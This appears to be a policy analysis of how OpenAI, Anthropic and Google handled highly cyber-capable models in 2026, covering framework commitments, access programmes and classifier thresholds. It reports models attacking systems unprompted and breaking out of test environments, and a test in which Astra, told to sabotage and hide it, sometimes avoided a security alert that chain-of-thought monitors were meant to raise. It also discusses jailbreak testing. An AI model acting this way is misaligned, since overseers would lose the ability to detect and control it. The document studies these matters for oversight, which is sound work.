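| What OpenAI wrote in 2025 | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| It would start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. | It announced stricter controls on 7 August, before it had confirmed the finding. |
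| At Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard. | It paused work on Astra that fell short of the new controls and continued the rest. |
| At Critical, its safeguards would have to "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development as well as at release. | It isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model and monitored Astra whenever it used tools. |
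| It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. | It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and it applied the old definitions on 1 September. |

The promise to halt is the difficult part. Forlini described it as a commitment to pause development once a model crossed the threshold. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the framework, interpreted the Critical level as "do not train further". But OpenAI continued some development of Astra, with smaller training runs and evaluations, while it strengthened its controls.

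OpenAI could argue in its defence that the promise applied only once it had established, on 1 September, that Astra was Critical. By then a halt would have achieved little, because the new controls were in place and the model was about to be released. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had announced the end of Astra's training by the time of the release.

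This defence is weak. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, describes how OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule this out. By that practice, Astra counted as Critical from 7 August. OpenAI also applied its strictest security requirements to Astra from early August because the model might be Critical.

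The better defence is that OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had specified what a Critical standard would involve. If the controls it announced on 7 August amounted to such a standard, it could continue any work that met them and was right to pause only the rest.

The August announcement listed types of control, such as isolated testing and restricted network access, without defining how strong each had to be. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had spent the preceding weeks defining stronger requirements, had started to put them into effect, and needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. A critic had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the responses to Critical capability were still unspecified. OpenAI seems to have been specifying them while development continued.

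OpenAI probably did not keep to the wording of its promise for at least part of August. Stopping only unsafe work is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but it is a looser rule than a halt. It also lets the company decide which work is safe when stopping would set it back most. This would count as safeguard erosion during development, though it is much less clear that competition caused it. OpenAI had also just shut down a good deal of its own research.

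Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to judge whether the model's safeguards were sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, assesses safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI followed this process for Astra and published the system card on the day of release, which it had not done for GPT-4o. It based its decision on Astra's own safeguards and did not rely on a provision that lets it relax safeguards after a rival releases a model less carefully.

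### What the safeguard tests measured

OpenAI gave most prominence to a test of cyber jailbreak attempts, in which Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The improvement is large, but the comparison exaggerates it. According to the system card, attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so a low score for Sol was expected. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker kept out of training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist the attackers it had trained against.

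OpenAI also ran the test on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards around the public version. The success rate against the whole system should therefore be lower than 8.5%, but the test didn't measure how much lower.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one prompt will probably resist a close copy. OpenAI may also close the account before the twentieth attempt. Still, the average refusal rate matters less to a determined attacker than the best jailbreak they can find. A more relevant test let attackers adapt over several turns and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

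An average also gives the same weight to an answer that explains a well-known attack as to one that helps build a new exploit for a hardened system, although the Critical threshold concerns only the second. The framework requires OpenAI to set a level of effectiveness that each safeguard must reach. The announcement of 1 September did not give that level, so readers could not tell whether 91.5% passed comfortably or narrowly.

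In a test more relevant to the released version, Astra ran without the special access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. It completed only 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, meaning code that demonstrates a flaw is real. OpenAI had therefore blocked most of the ability that made the model Critical, at least for users who ask openly.

OpenAI also had to guard against the model attacking something without being asked, as had happened in July. In one test, it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in more than half of the attempts, and Astra never did. The company cautioned that the test involved only two such targets and is therefore weak evidence about other situations. On 9 September, six days after the release, it expanded the system card's discussion of these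 limits.

One of OpenAI's safeguards is a set of monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor. Astra had far more control over the form of its reasoning. In medium-length reasoning, it followed instructions such as avoiding certain words 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

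OpenAI then told Astra to carry out sabotage in a replica of the company's systems and to hide it. The model sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that would have summoned the security team. A specialised monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught nearly all of these attempts. OpenAI stressed that it had ordered the model to evade detection and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules on its own. It also wrote that it would not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it had new ways to show that a model was well behaved.

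Monitoring of public use also has gaps. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes, and it can't automatically stop a task under some ways of connecting to Astra.

None of this shows that the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI tested the main ones, found most of them stronger than before, and published their weaknesses as well as their strengths. The public evidence does not show whether the release was premature by the definition used here, because there is no published threshold for "sufficiently".

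### Restraint, or a threshold passed in weeks

People can reasonably draw different conclusions from the month's events. On the favourable reading, a leading developer found its model was more dangerous than expected, told the public within a day, held back research and revenue, and released the model only with stronger protection. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Toner argued that what counts is taking as long as needed to meet a reasonable safety standard.

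On the other reading, OpenAI had warned for almost three years that a certain level of capability would require extreme caution, but the public had access to a model 27 days after it reached that level. OpenAI had not written the detailed rules for that level in advance. It wrote new requirements, decided that it had met them and restarted its largest training run, all before it formally announced that Astra was Critical.

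OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first released a model that it treated as High, so it did not build Astra's protection in just 27 days. A developer that already has most of the required safeguards can pass a threshold quickly without cheating, which makes the short interval less damning than it sounds. The more serious criticism is that nobody could have said beforehand what would count as passing. If OpenAI had published its Critical standard in 2025, outsiders could now check Astra against it.

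OpenAI slowed down alone, which also counts against a simple version of the argument from competition, in which no developer slows down unless its rivals do. But in the game described earlier, a developer waits regardless of its rival if it expects enough harm to itself from going ahead. The July incident must have raised OpenAI's estimate of that harm, since its own models had attacked other companies and it had not noticed for about a week. OpenAI insisted that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, and the extra restrictions on Astra did follow from a separate finding. Still, we can't tell from this case whether the framework would have delayed the model without the incident.

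Competition for staff usually gives a developer a reason to hurry, but it may have favoured OpenAI's pause, because the people the company risked losing wanted it to be careful. Several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

### Anthropic's decision not to pause

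Anthropic came to the opposite conclusion that month. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its pause in full, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It believed these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. Axios noted that the companies had swapped their usual roles, since Anthropic had generally been the more cautious in public.

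Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but the company had given them internet access by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment. This difference could justify different responses, because a developer whose containment failed has to rebuild it, while one that set up a test wrongly may only need to correct the settings. Alternatively, Anthropic may have judged a similar risk less severely.

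The two companies also had different rules to follow. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, reasoning that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. In June it called for a global pause. These positions are consistent, because a company can want everyone to stop and still think it pointless to stop alone. Anthropic's decision in August broke no promise, since it had already withdrawn the one to pause. Comparing only how well each developer followed its own rules would therefore make Anthropic look better than OpenAI for having promised less.

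OpenAI delayed Astra even though it could not count on Anthropic, its main competitor, to wait. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that developers and countries should start building ways to coordinate such slowdowns. Both companies had endorsed this position in an open letter on pacing. Without that coordination, the delay gave Anthropic a few weeks to gain ground.

*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) points out that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day OpenAI announced the Critical finding and two days before Astra came out. Fable 5.1's launch can't explain most of Astra's timing, because OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August and had been preparing Astra's safeguards for weeks. The launch might have brought Astra's release forward by a few days, but only internal messages or an abandoned release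 date could show that, and neither is public.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors want growing revenue, which a long delay would reduce. But they also want to avoid disasters, and a model that attacked a customer shortly before the sale could cost a company far more than a few weeks' income. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* expressed doubt that the pause would survive commercial pressure. Freedman expected the length of the pause to depend partly on the market and partly on how hard it is for a company to verify that its own models are safe.

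## Widening access before safeguards are ready

A developer can launch a dangerous model with good safeguards for fifty careful users, then let in thousands more before it can supervise them. Access widens too early if the developer admits a group of users before putting in place the safeguards it said that group requires. In a restricted access programme, those safeguards are mainly checks on people and their accounts. After a general release, nobody has vetted the users, so the developer must rely on blocking dangerous requests and watching for abuse.

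### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to members of a new programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

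Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. On 2 June it added about 150 more to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also had access.

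From 9 June, members could move to Claude Mythos 5, the same model as the public Claude Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards. By late August, Anthropic was also offering Mythos 5's security skills through partner companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

A much wider route opened on 6 October. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had until then loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for security professionals. It now includes the Mythos models as well, and anyone with a paid account can apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

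- Defense Access is for incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access is for writing exploits and for breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people each. They need background checks and evidence of expertise, such as professional certifications or a redacted report from an earlier test.
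- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, with up to 25 people per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Glasswing's members moved into this tier.

In six months, Anthropic went from choosing about 50 organisations for access to taking applications from individual bug hunters. These individuals do not get everything Glasswing's members got, because Anthropic varies what it blocks by tier and allows exploit development only in the upper two.

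### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI admitted large numbers of people much earlier. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February as a limited pilot around the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI expanded it in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could examine compiled software without the source code.

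In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider security service that combined its models with Codex, its coding agent. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's programme, though still controlled. OpenAI released a stronger cyber model on 22 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), OpenAI also began letting approved security vendors use GPT-5.5, with the looser safeguards of its own programme, in what they sell.

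On 10 August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two levels. Daybreak Blue, which it recommends for most defenders, gives them the general-purpose model without the outside systems that screen security requests, though the model's own trained refusals remain. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI trained specifically for security work, the newest of which was then GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests in a test, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2.0%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. For these requests, Blue users get hardly more help than the public, so the number of people with Red access matters far more than the number with Blue access.

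On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the first of these security models that it rated Critical, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI gave it to a small group within Daybreak Red and planned to extend it to all Red customers over the following weeks. Shao (2026) noted in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that it was OpenAI's fourth cyber model of the year.

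### Who followed whom

Google followed in September with the Fairwind Program for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the program had more than 650 partners on the day it was announced. Partners could give access only to their own security staff and had to use protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

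The table lists the main steps in 2026. The last column gives the time since the most recent listed step by a different developer.

| Date | Developer | Step | Who got access | Time since a rival's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber, with GPT-5.3-Codex | A limited pilot group | – |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations | About 2 months |
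| April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Thousands of individuals, hundreds of teams | Same month |
| May | OpenAI | Daybreak | Public and vetted users, at different levels | The next month |
| 2 June | Anthropic | Glasswing expansion | About 200 organisations | Within 5 weeks |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Public (Fable 5), Glasswing members (Mythos 5) | Within 6 weeks |
| 22 June | OpenAI | Stronger cyber model, partner programme | Vetted defenders and security vendors | 13 days |
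| 10 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red users | 62 days |
| By 25 August | Anthropic | Mythos 5 through security partners | Partners' customers | 15 days at most |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Public (Fable 5.1), vetted partners (Mythos 5.1) | 22 days |
| 2 September | Google | Fairwind, with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | More than 650 partners | 1 day |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Public, with most advanced security work blocked | 1 day |
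| 6 October | Anthropic | Three-tier Cyber Verification Program | Any approved applicant | 33 days |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | A few Daybreak Red customers | 30 days |

The shortest gaps between steps are the least informative about whether one developer was responding to another. Three developers acted on three consecutive days in September, but Google could not have recruited 650 partners overnight in response to Mythos 5.1. At most, a company with a finished product might have moved its announcement by a few days. From April to November, the three developers took a step every 18 days on average, so almost any step would have come soon after another developer's.

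Rivalry is easier to see in the design of the programmes. Anthropic began with a short list of institutions, and OpenAI with a large number of verified people. By October both had tiers, identity checks, a separate level for exploit writers and a way for security vendors to build on the models. Anthropic, whose programme had been narrower, made most of the changes. The companies may have copied each other to avoid losing customers, or they may have discovered the same practical needs.

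### The case for speed and the case for caution

Anthropic made a strong case for giving more defenders access when it wrote in its June post that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members were 0.1% of those who would need them.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast was right, defenders still waiting for access in December 2026 might get the capability no earlier than their attackers. In August, OpenAI similarly wrote that "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders is crucial".

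Fairness is another argument for widening access. A security firm outside the programme has to compete with one inside it, and a small software project may be as exposed as a large one. For years, security companies competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* added access to models to that list and asked whether firms without it could keep up.

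The case for a slow release starts with the model's capabilities. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had not made the model generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities". Simon Willison, a software developer who had no access to the model, considered the security risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". OpenAI, while arguing for wide access, acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks from misuse and from the models' own behaviour.

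Adding members also adds accounts that intruders can steal. Suppose each member has an independent 0.5% chance per year of an intruder using its access. The chance of at least one intrusion in a year is then 22% with 50 members, 63% with 200 and 96% with 650. In practice the risk varies between organisations, and those that join later are likely to be worse protected than Apple or Microsoft. Good monitoring can limit what an intruder does, but it has to cover every new member.

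The benefit may also grow more slowly than the number of users. By June, Anthropic considered finding flaws the easy part and verifying, reporting and patching them the bottleneck. A hospital that gets the model but has nobody to install patches gains little. This is a reason to provide staff and money along with access, and to give access first to the people who maintain widely used software, as Anthropic did.

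Much of the disagreement over how quickly to widen access can be resolved by specifying which users would gain it. The arguments for speed support admitting a water company's security team after adequate vetting, but they give much less support to a general release, which attackers can use on the same day as defenders. A developer that cites defenders' needs to justify a general release therefore has to show that its safeguards can distinguish defenders from attackers.

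### Users first, controls later

OpenAI's August expansion is a fairly clear case of a company giving users access before some controls were in place. When it offered GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, OpenAI already verified identities, monitored use and required users to sign legal statements about their work. But it said individual accounts would not need hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful, until 1 September. It also said it would improve monitoring over the following weeks and publish a system card with further tests later.

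OpenAI had not promised to have these measures before it widened access, so it broke no rule of its own, and people need time to buy keys. But it could have given the new model only to users who already had keys. Instead, for 22 days it accepted weaker protection than it thought the programme needed.

Anthropic did something similar when it opened new access tiers in October. It will not require phishing-resistant login, which prevents fake websites from stealing users' credentials, for Defense Access until 15 December, 70 days after the tiers opened. Anthropic had a better justification, because organisations in the two higher tiers needed this protection from the start, and the accounts with weaker protection could do less damage.

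The jump from 57.3% to 95.0% in completed requests is harder to classify. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High and below Critical, a rating that already required High safeguards, yet the model refused far less than its predecessor. This looks like safeguard erosion. OpenAI explained that security researchers had complained about persistent refusals, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported that many defenders were running into refusals across the leading models. These complaints show that refusals hindered defenders, but to count the change as recalibration, we would also need evidence that the stricter control was unnecessary.

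OpenAI tightened its account checks in the same weeks, so it was partly replacing refusals with stricter vetting. That can make sense in a programme for professionals, because their legitimate work often looks just like an attack. Whether the vetting made up for the fewer refusals depends on how many impostors and stolen accounts the checks catch, which a completion rate can't measure.

Competition may have led OpenAI to loosen its controls, but it loosened them only for vetted defenders, which fits the explanation that defenders had asked for the change. The defenders who ask are also customers a rival could win, since a penetration testing firm tired of refusals can apply to Anthropic instead. Looking at who benefits, the usual way to separate the two explanations, doesn't work here because the same firms benefit under both.

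With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI instead began with fewer customers than it already had in Daybreak Red. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that OpenAI launched the model with added identity and account requirements, more frequent checks when a user asks for something high-risk, and monitoring for rule-breaking by the model. OpenAI had also used a simulation of the Hugging Face incident to train the model to stay within the systems it has permission to test. OpenAI was therefore more careful with a model it rated as more dangerous, even though Anthropic had opened its own programme to applicants a month earlier.

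This caution may not last long, since OpenAI planned to admit the remaining Red customers within weeks. On the same day, it expanded early testing of Astra for defensive work to more organisations and individual researchers through Daybreak Blue. Google was also widening access. It had launched Fairwind with a light, cheap model meant for repeated scans of large codebases. By November, Shao reported, it was also offering vetted defenders its leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails.

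### One week in June

The release of Claude Fable 5 is the hardest case because Anthropic had just written that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for general access to Mythos-level capabilities. In its post of 2 June, it said that such access would require "highly robust safeguards that prevent the model's cyber capabilities from being misused", and that to its knowledge no other developer had them either. CyberScoop took this to mean that Anthropic would not release such models to the public.

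Seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that any customer could use. Anthropic described its safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic began working on these safeguards weeks before it launched Fable 5. In April it said that it would try out new safeguards on an upcoming, less dangerous Opus model, and that it eventually wanted to offer Mythos-class models widely. When it released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, it reported "swift progress" and expected to bring Mythos-class models to all customers "in the coming weeks". Anthropic later wrote that in the month before Fable 5's launch it had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, which puts the start of that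 push in early May.

The 2 June statement therefore came during preparations for a launch. The most charitable interpretation is that "yet to develop" meant "yet to finish", and that the last tests went well. The same post did say that Anthropic was working as quickly as it could towards a general release. Someone may also have drafted the sentence weeks earlier. A less charitable interpretation is that the safeguards were much the same on both dates and the company had changed what it meant by "robust".

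Either way, the sentence misled people who relied on it. Hospital staff who read it on 2 June could reasonably have expected the public to go months without such a model, while a reader who also knew of the 28 May statement would have expected only weeks.

### What the tests of Fable 5 could establish

Anthropic published many test results with the release. In one evaluation, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them. An outside partner made harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. These were single requests, which are easier to block than a long conversation.

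The safeguards also held up fairly well in harder tests. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding jailbreaks, and they found no universal one in over 1,000 hours. According to Quartz (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside organisations spent thousands of hours on such attacks before launch and also found no universal jailbreak. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, tried long sequences of real exploitation work and told Information Age that Fable 5 handed every step to Opus 4.8. O'Reilly called this an early signal and "not a scientific result".

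Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing doesn't rule out a fair number of them after release. If testers found them at random at an average rate of 3 per 1,000 hours, they would have a 5% chance of finding none. At that rate, 10,000 hours of attempts would produce about 30 successes. A public model attracts far more attackers than a bounty does, and they would also have longer to learn from each other. The rate of 3 per 1,000 hours is an upper limit, and the real rate may be much lower.

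The most troubling result came from the AI Security Institute, one of the strongest outside testers, which had made progress towards a universal jailbreak "within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic reported this openly and argued that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that the aim is to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch an attacker before any large-scale use.

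This is a sensible aim for a general release, but it is less than a plain reader would take "prevent" to mean in the 2 June post. Anthropic had described the safeguards it needed in terms such as "highly robust" and "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", which include no success rate, number of testing hours or rule for responding when a tester is making progress. Anthropic says it met this standard, but outsiders can neither confirm that nor show that the release was premature, for the same reason as with Astra three months later.

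Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the model. The order shows officials were worried, but not whether the safeguards met Anthropic's standard, since the government was not applying that standard.

### Why Anthropic released it then

Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune that the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The published tests support this to some extent, because they concern the risk that had kept the model restricted and the company had the results before the release. Anthropic has not said how many of the results arrived after 2 June. If most did, they would help explain why it changed its mind.

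Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, above all by programmers, office workers and companies with long, difficult projects. Requests from defenders can't explain that release. Organisations had lobbied Anthropic for Mythos Preview for two months, according to Axios, but they wanted its security skills, which Fable 5 doesn't provide. Anthropic met that demand by enlarging Glasswing and offering its members Mythos 5.

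Those are also the customers that OpenAI and Google could win. Yet Anthropic had no obvious rival release to answer that week. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 beat the competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every test in Anthropic's own benchmark results. But being ahead also creates pressure if the company expects its lead to last only 6 to 12 months, because each month of restriction is a month in which it could have sold something nobody else had.

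Investors may have mattered as much as rivals. Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. OpenAI announced its own confidential filing on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, as *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5, a ‘Mythos-Class’ Model* (2026) reported. TNW's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* described the launch as an answer to investors who had been asking how Anthropic could earn money from Mythos-class models without selling the tools for an attack. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8.

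The dates don't establish whether Anthropic planned the release or the listing first. It had announced the coming release by 28 May, before the filing became known, but a company prepares for a listing over months and knows its own schedule. On 4 June, it also called publicly for an option to slow AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The timing was awkward, five days before its most powerful general release, and suggests that the company was not coordinating every statement with its sales plans.

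Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A company that wants to launch sooner can accept safeguards that let too much through, or safeguards that block too much and annoy its customers. Anthropic chose the second option and also put more people on the problem. If commercial pressure brought the date forward, it also seems to have increased spending on safeguards and made the blocking stricter at launch, contrary to the simple argument that competition weakens safeguards.

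Anthropic had most plausibly decided by May, partly for commercial reasons, to sell a Mythos-class model as soon as it could defend doing so, and it then needed good enough test results. Outsiders cannot tell whether commercial pressure also lowered the standard for those results. They would need to know when the tests took place, when Anthropic fixed the launch date, what pass mark, if any, it had written down beforehand, and whether the AI Security Institute asked for more time. If Anthropic had a pass mark in May and Fable 5 met it in June, there would be little reason to suspect that the standard had been lowered.

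### The value of being the gatekeeper

Axios described restricted access as the "best of both worlds" for Anthropic and OpenAI, which can earn money from dangerous skills while keeping them away from strangers. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies would spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, almost twice as much as the year before. In August, OpenAI hired a chief revenue officer with a background in security software.

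Income from vetted customers can support restraint, because it reduces what a company loses by holding back a general release. Anthropic could afford to keep Mythos Preview from the public partly because large organisations were willing to pay more than twice the later price of Fable 5 for it.

The access programmes compete with each other for members. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage in April and a further $35 million fund for open-source developers in August. OpenAI later offered defenders $1 billion in credits, according to *Daybreak*. Free usage helps defenders who could not otherwise pay, but it also gets them used to one company's tools. Security vendors are especially valuable members because a vendor that builds a model into its products brings all its customers along. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes putting the models directly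 into such products and services. This competition gives developers a reason to approve applicants quickly and grant most of what they ask for, even if they never open the models to the public.

Anthropic has so far been fairly strict with vendors. Each product needs its own approval, and customers may not write prompts for the model or see its raw output. In the autumn, high demand was pushing Red Team applications past the two-week target, so the company had not cleared its queue by skipping the checks.

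Critics worry about the power that restricted access gives a few companies. Glasswing's launch partners included the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and their competitors had to ask Anthropic for the same tool. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion. Applicants it rejects can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

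The developer that controls access to a restricted programme also sees its members' work. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data so that it can watch for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some members feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. A safety lead at OpenAI told Johnson that members could still opt out of training, and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. This monitoring is one of the main safeguards a restricted programme has, so members have to trust the developer with their work to get access to its model.

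An independent body could take over some of these decisions. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might be the best place for large security projects of this kind in the medium term. In October Anthropic was still deciding on applications itself, and the US government was involved only in the highest tier.

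## Weaker controls: the cost of blocking and the argument that rivals will release anyway

After a general release, a developer can still change how much its safeguards block, at any time and without announcing it. It faces two pressures to block less. Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, who may leave for a rival. Once a rival offers the same capability, the developer can also argue that its own safeguards no longer protect anyone.

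### Where a classifier draws the line

A classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer sets the threshold above which the classifier blocks it. Any threshold produces some mistakes, because a program's owner and an attacker may send identically worded requests.

Anthropic explained in June 2026 how it chose the level of blocking for Claude Fable 5. The classifiers block cybersecurity requests that are plainly harmful, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ones that are ambiguous, such as one to find the flaws in a program, which could well be defensive work. They also block some requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any model the company had launched before.

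Harmful requests are rare, so a larger margin catches a few more of them and a great many harmless ones. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the developer compares two settings:

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 900 (90%) | 100 | 4,995 (0.5%) |
| Large margin | 990 (99%) | 10 | 39,960 (4%) |

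The large margin stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks almost 35,000 more harmless ones, or about 390 for each additional harmful request stopped. Blocking that many is well justified if it prevents an attack on a hospital, but excessive if it only withholds something that any search engine would have found.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get an attacker only slightly past the line, so they produce answers from within the margin and nothing more dangerous. Anthropic judged that all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June were of this kind. If the developer later shrinks the margin, the same jailbreaks may reach harmful requests, even if every request it newly allows is harmless. To count as recalibration, the change needs evidence about both the newly allowed requests and those that jailbreaks could then reach.

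A developer can also block fewer requests by building a more accurate classifier, which wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests and misses fewer harmful ones, or by applying stricter limits to some users than to others. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it could refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. A fall in the number of blocked requests alone therefore doesn't show that safeguards have weakened. To judge that, outsiders would also need to know how many harmful requests now get through.

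### What safeguards cost

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varies widely between users, and a biologist may see several blocks a day while a novelist sees none. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which could be a serious obstacle for a law firm or a hospital. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Three weeks later, Anthropic tightened them with a classifier that flags harmless coding more often, because Amazon researchers had found a way around the original safeguards.

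OpenAI warned Astra's users to expect "more friction than we ultimately intend". A false alarm can slow, pause or stop a job, even a long one with no obvious connection to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would also block some of the work agencies and businesses do to secure their own systems.

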